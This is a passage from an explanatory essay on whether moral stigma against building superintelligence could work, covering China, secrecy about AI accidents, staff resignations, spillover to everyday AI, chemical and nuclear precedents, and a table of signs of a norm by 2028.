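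Most of these channels need a free press, independent investors and employees who can resign in public, so they would work poorly in China. The Chinese government could stop a domestic AI project faster than any democracy, and it sometimes responds to outside disapproval. It imprisoned He Jiankui after scientists around the world condemned his gene-edited babies. But his experiment embarrassed the government and offered no strategic gain, so the case may not show how the government would treat a superintelligence project.

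A commentary published by RUSI, the British defence think tank, argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. If Chinese leaders came to believe this about superintelligence, they would have reason to stop whether or not anyone shamed them. Stigma in the West cannot convince them by itself, but it might help a little by discouraging Western companies from building superintelligence. If those companies kept building it, Chinese leaders would have less reason to believe the danger is real.

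### Could stigma make the danger worse?

The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons, and stigma could drive AI development into secrecy in the same way. Supporters of a ban can reply that frontier training needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes large training runs harder to hide than a laboratory. But monitoring chips and electricity would do little to reveal models that a company uses only internally.

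Secrecy about accidents is a more immediate worry. Anthropic found its own breaches because OpenAI had disclosed one, and a company that expected disgrace might not look for them. Lawmakers could reduce this secrecy by punishing concealment much more heavily than an accident reported promptly, but campaigners would also have to avoid treating every disclosure as proof of guilt.

One objection to stigma is that people who take moral disapproval seriously are likely to leave first, so less worried colleagues would run the projects. Coxon's resignation removed someone concerned about extinction from a company that was still building. Supporters of stigma can answer that careful insiders have achieved modest results so far, since Amodei's main example of restraint is a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. They can also argue that a developer short of staff and money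 moves more slowly, but stigma might barely affect a company backed by a rich owner or a state. The objection is therefore strong against disapproval alone and much weaker against a law that binds careful and careless developers alike.

Disapproval of superintelligence could also spread to AI in general, including tools that help doctors or translators. Goffman observed that stigma passes to whatever is associated with its bearer, and Trump's new terminology makes people more likely to confuse the two kinds of AI. In November 2026, American communities voted on about 45 data-centre measures and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Landes attributes these votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, so they are not evidence of a moral judgement about either kind.

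Miotti insists that a ban "is not about AI in general", and he considers AI vital for defence and science. Chemical weapons are an encouraging precedent, because chemical companies survived the stigma on gas and lobbied for the treaty against it. Nuclear power is less encouraging. Germany's movement against nuclear weapons overlapped with its movement against reactors, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. AI is more like the nuclear case, since the same companies and chips, and often the same models, would serve both accepted and condemned purposes.

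### What a norm would look like by 2028

Burnham's proposed compact will be an early test. The Manchester summit is scheduled for 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The table lists this test and several others.

| Where to look | December 2026 | Evidence of a norm by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 22 countries back human control | About 65 back a prohibition, including one with a leading developer |
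| Manchester summit | Four proposed guardrails | An agreed text that names something nobody may build |
| Company language | Some companies use "superintelligence" in their names | Companies drop the word or deny that they are building it |
| Company conduct | Delays of weeks | A leading developer gives up a system it could build because building it would be wrong |
| Investors | Money still available | Large funds exclude developers and stay out while AI shares rise |
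| Recruitment | A few public resignations | Developers struggle to hire qualified researchers, even at higher pay |

If companies began denying that they were building superintelligence, that would be evidence of stigma, since Iraq and Syria both denied using gas once the norm against it was strong. But a company could easily rename its laboratory and continue the same work. It would be much harder to fake giving up a system it knew how to build while a competitor went ahead.
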